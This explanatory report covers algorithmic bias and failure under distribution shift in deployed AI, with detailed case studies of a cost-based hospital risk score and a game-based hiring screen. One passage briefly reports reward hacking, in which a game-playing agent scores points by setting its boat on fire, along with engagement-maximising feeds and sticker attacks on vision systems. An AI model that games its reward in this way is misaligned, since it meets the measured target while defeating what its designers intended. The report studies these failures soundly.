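# Algorithmic Bias and Failure in Unforeseen Situations: Ten Cases from Deployed AI Systems

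## What the four kinds of failure are and where they enter a learned system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help decide which patients get extra care, which job applicants reach an interview, whose face matches a police photograph and when a driverless taxi should brake. Most of them are learned systems, which means that engineers collect examples and run a training procedure that extracts a rule from those examples, rather than writing the rule themselves. Such systems can be very accurate and still fail, and they fail in similar ways across products that otherwise have little in common.

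Four kinds of failure recur. Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a system's errors or decisions affect different groups of people, and that difference needs justification. A failure in novel circumstances is wrong behaviour in a situation that was absent or rare in training and testing. An action contrary to human intent serves the measured goal or finishes the task, but goes against what the designers or users wanted. A failure to grasp human context is an error that occurs because the system lacked, or did not use, information about the purpose, culture, relationship or circumstances behind an input.

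### From examples to decisions

Take a program that reads chest X-rays. Each training example has an input, written $x$ (the image), and a label, written $y$, which is the recorded answer that the model has to predict: "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". The examples come from particular patients, scanners and hospitals, and the probabilities with which different examples turn up form the training distribution, $P$. The model, $f$, is a function full of adjustable numbers that turns an image into a score. A loss function, $L$, puts a price on each mistake. Training adjusts the numbers to make the average price small. In notation close to that of Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, training looks for the $f$ that minimises

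$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,L(f(x),\,y)\,]$$

which reads: the average loss over examples from $P$. Nobody has the whole of $P$. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* that developers minimise the average over the examples they do have, and hope that it tracks the real one.

Developers or users turn a score into a decision by picking a threshold, the score above which the system flags, matches, recommends or alerts. Lowering the threshold raises the false positive rate, the share of people without the condition whom the system wrongly flags, while raising it increases the false negative rate, the share of people with the condition whom the system misses. No threshold is neutral. Suresh and Guttag observe, for example, that a police force may care most about not missing anyone dangerous, while the people it polices care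 about false accusations.

Often a person then acts on the result, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes voice-recognition software that the testing organisation ETS used to look for cheating in an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, a rate that should have discredited it. Human reviewers still classed more than half of the flagged tests as invalid, and the government cancelled visas on that basis.

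Chatbots fit the same scheme with one addition. A language model is first trained to predict the next word, so $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the word that followed. Developers then usually train it further on a reward signal, a number that takes the place of the loss, except that training increases it instead of reducing it.

Finally the system goes into use, where inputs come from a deployment distribution, $Q$. What matters to people there is a different average:

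$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,z,y^*)\sim Q}\,[\,C(f(x),\,y^*)\,]$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, $z$ is any information relevant to that answer that the model never receives, and $C$ is the actual harm a mistake does to the people it affects. Training lowers the average loss, but this reduces the actual harm only to the extent that the two expressions match. Each of the four failures starts from a term where they can differ.

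### Where each failure enters

The label $y$ may be a poor stand-in for $y^*$. The outcome people care about is often impossible to record, so developers use a measurable proxy, such as arrests in place of crimes or grade average in place of student success. (A neutral-looking input, such as a postcode, is also called a proxy when it carries information about group membership.) Random errors in the label do little lasting harm because they cancel out with enough data, but errors that differ by group do not. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents are arrested more often for the same conduct, and a model trained on arrests will rate them as more dangerous.

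Algorithmic bias also enters through $P$, when the training data contain too few examples of some groups of people. According to Suresh and Guttag, about 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America and Western Europe. Even with a representative sample, a model can perform badly for a small group, because a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies 5% of the examples, and errors on those examples have little effect on the average loss.

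Knowing which term is at fault matters because the repairs differ. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the gap shrinks. Her colleague has a model, trained on human assessors' ratings, that predicts job candidates' suitability and scores women low. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes because the added ratings are skewed in the same way as the originals. The two examples also show different forms of bias. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a catalogue of more than 1,700 risks, has separate entries for unequal treatment of groups and unequal performance across them.

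Failures in novel circumstances come from the gap between $P$ and $Q$. Engineers who build safety-critical machines specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the machine should work safely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains the idea with traffic signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the car may still misread it if only a few training pictures show it. Both signs are novel circumstances in the sense used here, whereas misreading a common sign that the model failed to learn is an ordinary error.

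Actions contrary to human intent come from the gap between $L$, or the reward signal, and the real cost $C$. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) call these failures of specification, and their everyday example is the social media feed. Platforms train the feed to maximise engagement, so it promotes conspiracy theories because they are engaging. Reward hacking is a more extreme version, in which a system scores well on the reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Researchers have watched a system controlling a boat in a video game learn to set the boat on fire because doing so earned points. The training had not malfunctioned, since it raised the number that its designers had chosen.

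That leaves $z$. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists omitted-variable bias among the basic ways that data go wrong, along with historical, measurement and representation bias. Suppose that 97 of every 100 people who send the message "I'm going to kill you" are joking with a friend, and 3 mean it. A model that receives only the words must give all 100 messages the same score, so any threshold either flags the 97 jokes or misses the 3 threats. More examples of the sentence alone would not help, because the missing fact is the relationship between sender and receiver. Sometimes the input includes that fact but the system doesn't use it. The result for the user is the same, but this failure needs a different remedy, since supplying more information would achieve little.

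### Unfair bias, statistical bias and deliberate harm

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, point out that some writers use "bias" as a description and others as an accusation. They prefer an older, neutral sense, in which bias means deviation from a standard, and then ask which standard applies. Statistical bias is deviation from a statistical standard, such as the true population value. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology report *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues contrast statistical bias with random error, which, unlike bias, balances out on average. They add that this statistical view does not cover the full range of risks.

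In 2018, for example, women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have had no statistical bias, but it could still have reinforced a stereotype. Suresh and Guttag report that Google deliberately departed from the statistics by changing its results to show a higher proportion of women. Differences between groups are also not always unfair. A medical model may need a patient's sex to interpret symptoms correctly, whereas an employer would struggle to justify using an applicant's sex. The definition of algorithmic bias therefore includes the clause "which needs justification", because an unexplained difference is a reason to demand an explanation, and the explanation may be a good one.

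All four kinds of failure are accidents, meaning that nobody intended the harm. Hoffmann, who drew on more than 200 incidents, distinguishes unintended harm from systems built to do harm, misuse by users and attacks from outside. The same weakness can cause an accident or allow an attack. Arnold and Toner give the example of researchers who made vision systems ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on the signs. If snow had caused the same error, it would count as a failure in novel circumstances. Accidents are harder to distinguish when a company ignored a harm it could easily have foreseen, and Hoffmann concedes that outsiders can rarely see enough of a company's decisions to judge.

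An incident can involve several kinds of failure at once. Arnold and Toner describe a hypothetical skin-cancer app that was trained and tested mainly on data from northern Europe and then misses cancers on dark skin. They correctly classify this as a failure on unfamiliar inputs, since $Q$ differs from $P$, but it is just as clearly a case of algorithmic bias. Because the four names describe overlapping causes and effects, trying to assign an incident to only one of them is usually a waste of effort.

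### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train a system and the data that the system meets in use, or $P \neq Q$. Its main forms follow from a piece of elementary probability. The chance of meeting a given input with a given label splits in two ways,

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

and each form of shift changes one factor while its partner stays put.

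In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the right answer for any given input, $P(y\mid x)$, does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons, where a cat is still labeled a cat. According to *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023), a model can fail under this kind of shift because inputs contain features that go with the label only in the training data. *Environment and Distribution Shift* also describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, so the detector learned the texture and failed badly in a real car.

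In label shift, how common each class is, $P(y)$, changes, while what each class looks like, $P(x\mid y)$, stays the same. Influenza causes much the same symptoms in January as in July, but many more people have it in January. Suppose a model catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. If 20% of 1,000 winter patients are ill, it flags 180 ill patients and 80 healthy ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill, is 69%. If 2% of 1,000 summer patients are ill, the same model flags 18 ill patients and 98 healthy ones, and its positive predictive value drops to 16%.

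Concept shift alters $P(y\mid x)$ itself, the relation between input and right answer. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a translation program that learned the word in one region will pick the wrong one in another. This is the hardest form to deal with. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues that no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind, because the change happens outside anything the learner has seen; somebody has to supply new labelled examples. (Usage varies a little. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class, which is looser than their own formula for it.)

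Developers can detect covariate shift without knowing any right answers, by training a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. They can also correct for it by giving each training example the weight $Q(x)/P(x)$, so that cases more common in use than in training count for more. The correction fails where $P(x)$ is zero, because the training data has no examples there to reweight, so it can't help a self-driving car that meets a wholly unfamiliar scene. Concept shift can be harder to detect, because the inputs may look exactly as they did before.

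Deploying a model can itself cause the shift. If a bank found that borrowers in dress shoes repay their loans and began lending on that basis, applicants would soon all wear dress shoes without being any more creditworthy. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that introducing a predictor can produce concept shift even when the inputs stay the same, and that this can change both accuracy and fairness. A system that passed a bias test before launch may therefore fail the same test a year later.

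### A failure that an average hides

Consider a model that is 98% accurate on 90% of people and 68% accurate on the other 10%. Its average accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 68\% = 95\%$$

which looks respectable. Among 1,000 people it makes 50 mistakes: 18 in the group of 900 and 32 in the group of 100. A tenth of the people bear 64% of the errors, at sixteen times the error rate of everyone else. A model that was 95% accurate for both groups would report the identical average. Now move the model to a town where the smaller group is half of the population. Average accuracy falls to 83%, although the model treats each kind of person exactly as before. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this change in the mix of groups as sub-population shift, and it is one way in which an old bias can surface as a new breakdown.

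Test data can hide such a gap. Dark-skinned women appear in only 4.4% of the images in one common face benchmark that Suresh and Guttag cite, so a program that failed on all of them could still score above 95%.

The problem is worse when nobody has recorded who belongs to the group. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that looked for collapsed lungs in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without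 one. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the model could do well by responding to the tube. It did worse on untreated patients, whose lives were at risk. This was a retrospective test of one model, with one radiologist labeling the subgroups, so the exact figures can't be assumed to hold for other products, but the mechanism is hard to dispute.

Finding such groups takes deliberate work, and the columns in a hospital database may not help. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically relevant failures do not always match the information most readily available to developers. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) ignored patient records and grouped X-rays by the pattern of fine and coarse detail in the image. Model performance varied more between these groups than between random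 groups of the same size and make-up, at times nearly twice as much. The researchers work for a company and their paper was still under review, but the result fits the earlier one in showing that a check by age, sex and race can miss a serious gap.

### Grades of evidence

Claims about failing systems rest on different kinds of evidence, listed below from strongest to weakest. This order is a working convention, not an official scale.

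| Grade | What it can establish | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether the system caused a difference, because chance decided who used it | Trial conditions may differ from ordinary use |
| Audit of real decisions | How often errors occur, and on whom they fall | Needs access to records, and the recorded outcome may itself be a proxy |
| Official investigation | How a particular failure came about, from documents that outsiders cannot demand | Usually covers one event or one company and yields no error rate |
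| Company's own account | Internal details that nobody else holds | The company chooses what to disclose |
| Single reported incident | That the failure can happen | Gives no idea of how often |

External validation counts as an audit here. Independent people test a model on data from a place or time not used to build it. Legal proceedings can also uncover failures, as an official investigation would. In Arkansas, an algorithm set the hours of home care for people with disabilities, and many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed. When they complained, neither the state agency nor the vendor found anything wrong. According to Hoffmann, only a lawsuit exposed the errors, which had made the calculations wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries.

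The order ranks evidence by how far its findings generalise, and it should not be applied mechanically. A small trial with the wrong participants can be less informative than a good audit. A company that admits a fault against its own interest is more credible than one that announces a success. Complete logs can establish beyond doubt that an incident happened, but a single incident can't show how often such incidents occur, especially since journalists report the striking cases rather than the dull ones.

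## A hospital risk score that used cost to stand for illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes for patients with too many illnesses for ordinary appointments to manage. These programmes provide dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems buy software that predicts who needs one most. In 2019, the industry estimated that such software scored about 200 million people a year in the United States.

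*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest products. The paper did not name it, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Impact Pro, which Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, sold to hospitals. The researchers had access that outsiders rarely get to the software's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was trained to predict and the patients' later medical records.

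The hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the case went to the patient's own doctor, who received extra information from the records and decided whether the programme would help.

The software used the previous year's insurance claims, which gave each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. Its makers deliberately left out race. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual argument for doing so, that medical formulas containing race reinforce harmful racial attitudes and widen inequalities. Opponents reply that including race makes predictions more accurate for everyone. Leaving out race did not prevent bias in this case, because the bias came from the label,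 which used cost to stand for illness.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong quantity

The label was a patient's total medical spending in the following year, which depends on how much care the patient receives as well as how ill they are. At this hospital, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Spending is still a tempting proxy for illness because sicker people generally use more care and insurers keep exact records of what they pay.

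Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A and $1,500 on patients in group B, and a model predicts each patient's costs to the dollar.

| Patient | Group | Chronic conditions | Predicted and actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | A | 5 | $10,000 |
| Carla | B | 6 | $9,000 |
| Ben | A | 4 | $8,000 |
| David | B | 5 | $7,500 |

If the programme has three places, they go to Anna, Carla and Ben, and David is left out although he is sicker than Ben. A score of $9,000 corresponds to 4.5 conditions in group A and 6 in group B, so at any given score, patients in group B have a third more conditions than patients in group A. A more powerful model could not fix this, because the model already predicts cost perfectly.

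Statisticians call a score calibrated across two groups if the same score means the same average outcome in both. For a score $R$, an outcome $Y$, and White and Black patients $W$ and $B$, that is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, W] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, B]$$

In the example, the equation holds when $Y$ is cost but not when $Y$ is illness. This can happen even if the model has no data on group membership, because last year's bills can already reflect the lower spending, just as other seemingly neutral inputs can act as proxies for race.

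The hospital spent less on Black patients even though everyone in the sample had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues point to several possible reasons, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, long-standing mistrust of medicine, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, in which those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they often received care late.

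### What the hospital's records showed

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients.

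Diagnoses are an imperfect measure of health because a patient has to see a doctor to get one. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis from poor medical care among the common flaws in health data. If Black patients' illnesses went unrecorded more often, the count of conditions would understate the gap. The researchers therefore also compared test results and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, poorer kidney function and more severe anaemia.

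Comparing only average scores and selection rates would have missed the bias against Black patients, and the score would have seemed to favour them. Black patients had slightly higher scores on average than White patients, and they made up 17.7% of those the software selected automatically, compared with 11.9% of the sample. But they were also much sicker on average, so a score that tracked illness would have selected many more of them.

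To estimate how many more Black patients a fairer selection would include, the researchers simulated one. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on the conditions patients turned out to have, which are unavailable when a model makes its predictions, so 46.5% indicates the size of the problem but does not forecast what a repaired product would achieve.

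The doctors who reviewed the cases corrected little of the score's bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have produced 26.9%.

This was a strong audit of real decisions, but it covered one product in one health system and compared only two racial groups. The researchers also relied on the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients gain most from extra care. They did not measure how much harm came to patients the programme passed over.

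### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models of their own on the hospital's data. The models used the same kinds of input, again without race, and differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

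| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels look defensible, and the models perform similarly on ordinary measures of accuracy. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

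The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished this analysis and showed it the results. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced its label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

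That replication largely answers the concern about relying on a single hospital, especially since the product's own maker carried it out. The 84% is weaker evidence because it describes only how a revised model scored patients in stored data. It doesn't measure how many more Black patients later received help or whether their health improved.

### Whether cost was a legitimate target

Optum did not accept the researchers' conclusion. Government Technology reported UnitedHealth's statement that the model was "highly predictive of cost", which the study had also shown. An insurer has reason to predict cost, because it pays the bills, the programmes exist partly to reduce them, and it might well save most on the patients who will cost most. Predicting cost was also standard practice. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted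 cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues grant that choosing total cost was reasonable, but they argue against it even from the insurer's point of view. Care-management programmes increase spending on primary care and home help, and save money by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. An insurer looking for savings should therefore predict avoidable cost. The model trained on avoidable cost captured more of it than the model trained on total cost (21.5% against 18.7%) and selected more Black patients. The model trained on illness captured 18.2%, almost as much as the total-cost model. Total cost would still be a sensible target for an insurer setting next year's budget, but the case for using it to decide who gets a nurse is weak.

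Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum also called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems choose patients using many kinds of information besides cost. Doctors at the hospital in the study did consider other information, but the enrolled group was still much like the one the score alone would have selected. Other hospitals may have relied less on the score.

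In a letter dated 25 October 2019, the date of the journal issue, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner told UnitedHealth's chief executive that the company must show the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes the letter as calling the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". The letter carries legal weight, but it cited the *Science* paper and adds no independent evidence. The financial services department later told insurers to test their AI systems for unfair discrimination and look for less biased alternatives, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. That guidance covers underwriting and pricing,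 not the selection of patients for extra care.

### Later tests of the remedy

The original researchers could not publish patients' records, so they released artificial records that imitate them. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues re-audited these data in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026). They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, which averaged 1.35, close to the observed average of 1.36. They then grouped the records by similarity in the features that predict illness. For the sickest group, about a third of the records, the score predicted 0.78 conditions too few, and for the healthier groups it predicted too many.

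The racial gap had two parts. The sickest group contained 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the White patients', so an error that affected very ill people of both races fell more often on Black patients. Within that group, the score also underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 more conditions than White patients'. Modenesi and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether their label was cost or illness. Switching from cost to illness narrowed the overall racial gap by 0.47 conditions and left a gap of 0.13, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.25.

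The model trained on cost also overestimated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, an error that a check by race would not have found. The model trained on illness showed no such gap. This supports the original remedy and suggests that it is incomplete, but the artificial records come from the same hospital's data, so the result is not evidence about other populations.

Developers would ideally catch a bad label before building a product around it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a way to do this on a public set of insurance claims. The researchers drew a sample of 1,024 records, 3% of the total, with equal numbers of Black and White patients, and labelled it in turn with total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. They report that this sample was enough to identify the least biased label, though such a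 method can only choose among recorded outcomes.

Heart disease calculators offer a rough test of what changing the label does outside care management. Coots and colleagues describe the Framingham Risk Score, an early calculator doctors used to decide who should take statins. It predicted only coronary heart disease, not heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include heart failure, and their developers report that the predictions are suitably calibrated for Black patients. Yet replacing the previous standard calculator with PREVENT would make about 17 million fewer adults eligible for statins or blood-pressure drugs, and the change would affect a larger proportion of Black adults than of White adults. That may be the right outcome, since the previous standard calculator overestimated risk in every racial group. PREVENT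 also dropped race as an input, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new label.

A label that measures health directly can have the same defect as cost. Some models for lung cancer screening predict how many years of life a scan would add. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, which researchers attribute to conditions such as income and where people live. A model trained on years gained may therefore predict a smaller benefit from a scan for Black patients. Coots and colleagues therefore write only that label bias is fixable "at least in some circumstances".

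## A hiring test whose racial gaps disappeared in the average

Employers seldom find out how the people they turned away would have done the job, so they can't check hiring software the way Obermeyer and colleagues could check a hospital's risk score against blood tests. Bias tests of hiring software therefore usually compare how often it recommends people from different groups, and the result depends heavily on which applications are included.

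*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Software from a single vendor, pymetrics, screened every application. The vendor supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information before publication but gave it no veto over the findings.

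### From games to a recommendation

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. The software recorded how they played and reused the record if they applied for another position screened by pymetrics within 330 days.

For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 players who currently worked for the client in the role from random player profiles in the pymetrics database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and a score below it meant "do not recommend", although some clients saw three or five grades instead of two. On average, the software recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. Positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, so the researchers assume that recruiters rarely considered the other 41.8%, but they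 could not observe employers' final decisions.

The label is again a proxy for job performance. Such a model learns which applicants play the games like current employees, and those may not be the applicants who would do the job well. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing which employees serve as examples. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of job performance, so they could not determine how well the games predict it.

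### The four-fifths rule

US regulators have a rule of thumb for deciding whether a hiring procedure deserves a closer look. Let $s_g$ be the selection rate of group $g$, meaning the share of its applicants who pass, and let $s_h$ be the rate of the group that passes most often. The impact ratio is

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_h}$$

and a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, counts as a large gap. Luck can easily produce a large gap among a handful of applicants, so there is a second condition. With $n_g$ and $n_h$ applicants in the two groups and a combined selection rate of $q$, the test statistic is

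$$z = \frac{s_h - s_g}{\sqrt{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n_g} + \dfrac{q(1-q)}{n_h}}}$$

and it must reach 1.96. If both groups really had the same chance of passing, a gap that large in either direction would turn up about 5% of the time. A position that meets both conditions shows adverse impact on the group.

Suppose that two jobs each attract 100 White and 100 Black applicants.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
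|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Job B | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.86 |
| Both jobs pooled | 110 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.91 |

Job A fails, with a ratio of 0.60 and a $z$ of 2.9. (With the same rates but only 10 applicants per group, $z$ would be 0.9, and luck could reasonably explain the gap.) Job B passes, and so does the pooled total. The pooled total passes because job B's higher rate for Black applicants offsets half of job A's gap, though this doesn't help the Black applicants rejected for job A.

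### The same data, pooled and separated

With all positions pooled, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, above the four-fifths (0.80) threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion in a published pooled analysis.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 136 met both conditions. With hundreds of tests, some positions will meet the conditions by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence and is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged. After the correction, 82 positions remained,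 or 10.62% of the 772.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The last column is larger than the one before it for Black and Asian applicants because some of the affected positions drew many applicants. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but in the paper that is the share of applications. In fact, 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-recommended group, another 40,833 applications would have gone through. Gaps between men and women were much rarer,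 with 17 positions showing adverse impact on women and one on men.

The correction accounts for failures that would appear by chance when the data is split finely, and the pattern in the table is hard to explain by chance anyway. Splitting by job also follows US guidelines, which apply the rule to each job because its purpose is to catch individual employers who discriminate. The choice between splitting and merging data matters in New York City, where Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates hiring algorithms. Bommasani and colleagues read the city's guidance as having auditors merge a vendor's data from several employers, and pymetrics would have passed such an audit.

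None of this proves that an employer broke the law. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but an employer may still defend a test that serves a genuine business need. The researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the same need. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country (more than half gave none), so for many of these positions the American rule is a benchmark without legal force. The ratio also compares only selection rates, and other measures of fairness can conflict with it.

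Race is missing for about 60% of applicants. The researchers therefore expect their counts to be too low, because they could not test positions with too few applicants of known race or count affected applicants who had not stated their race. That is plausible for the totals, but the measured gaps could be too large or too small if applicants who disclose their race differ from those who don't.

### A racial gap without a racial input

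The games reveal no names, photographs or addresses. A gap can still arise if groups play differently on average and the client's staff play more like one group than another. Suppose 60% of group A and 45% of group B click quickly, and a model recommends fast clickers because the current staff click quickly. The impact ratio is then 45/60, or 0.75, even though the model has no information about race and treats all fast clickers alike.

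Nobody has shown that this happened at pymetrics. Dan Jurafsky, a co-author of the paper, told Stanford University that "we don't know what is causing these disparities". The gap is especially puzzling because pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model before using it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process included a constraint meant to do this. A distribution shift between the developer's data and the actual applicants could explain the gap, but Bommasani and colleagues could not see enough of the development process to test that explanation.

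Sarah Bana, another co-author, told HR Dive that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. Bana suggests that employers regularly let a random sample of applicants past the software and see how they do. This would take some of recruiters' time, but it would give employers information they otherwise lack about the people they reject.

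### Rejection by every employer at once

An algorithmic monoculture exists when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. One worry is systemic rejection, in which a person is rejected everywhere they apply. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four pymetrics-screened positions, 10% received no recommendations. Of the 522 who applied to ten, 4% (about 20 people) received none. The second figure has attracted more attention, but it is based on far fewer people. Most applicants (84%) applied to only one position.

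Some people will fail everywhere by bad luck, so the researchers compared these rates with what independent decisions would produce. If position $j$ recommends a share $s_j$ of its applicants, the chance of failing at all $k$ positions is

$$(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k)$$

If each position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions and 0.02% of those who applied to ten would be rejected from all of them. The study's baseline is more careful because it uses each position's actual rejection rate, but the observed rates were still significantly higher.

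An applicant's outcomes at different companies were linked for two known reasons. Some 42 models served more than one company, so the few applicants to two companies that shared a model received the same score at both. Far more often, different models scored the same stored gameplay and weighted its features similarly.

However, even employers that use their own recruiters should agree more often than independence predicts, because many would accept the same strong applicants and reject the same weak ones. To see what happens without a shared vendor, Bommasani and colleagues turned to an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of total rejection in that experiment matched the independent baseline. But Kline and colleagues had designed their CVs to be equally appealing, which removed the differences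 in ability that would make separate employers agree. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess at pymetrics came from the shared vendor and how much from differences among applicants. Bommasani and colleagues concede that their lack of data on applicants' quality affects this finding, though not the finding of adverse impact.

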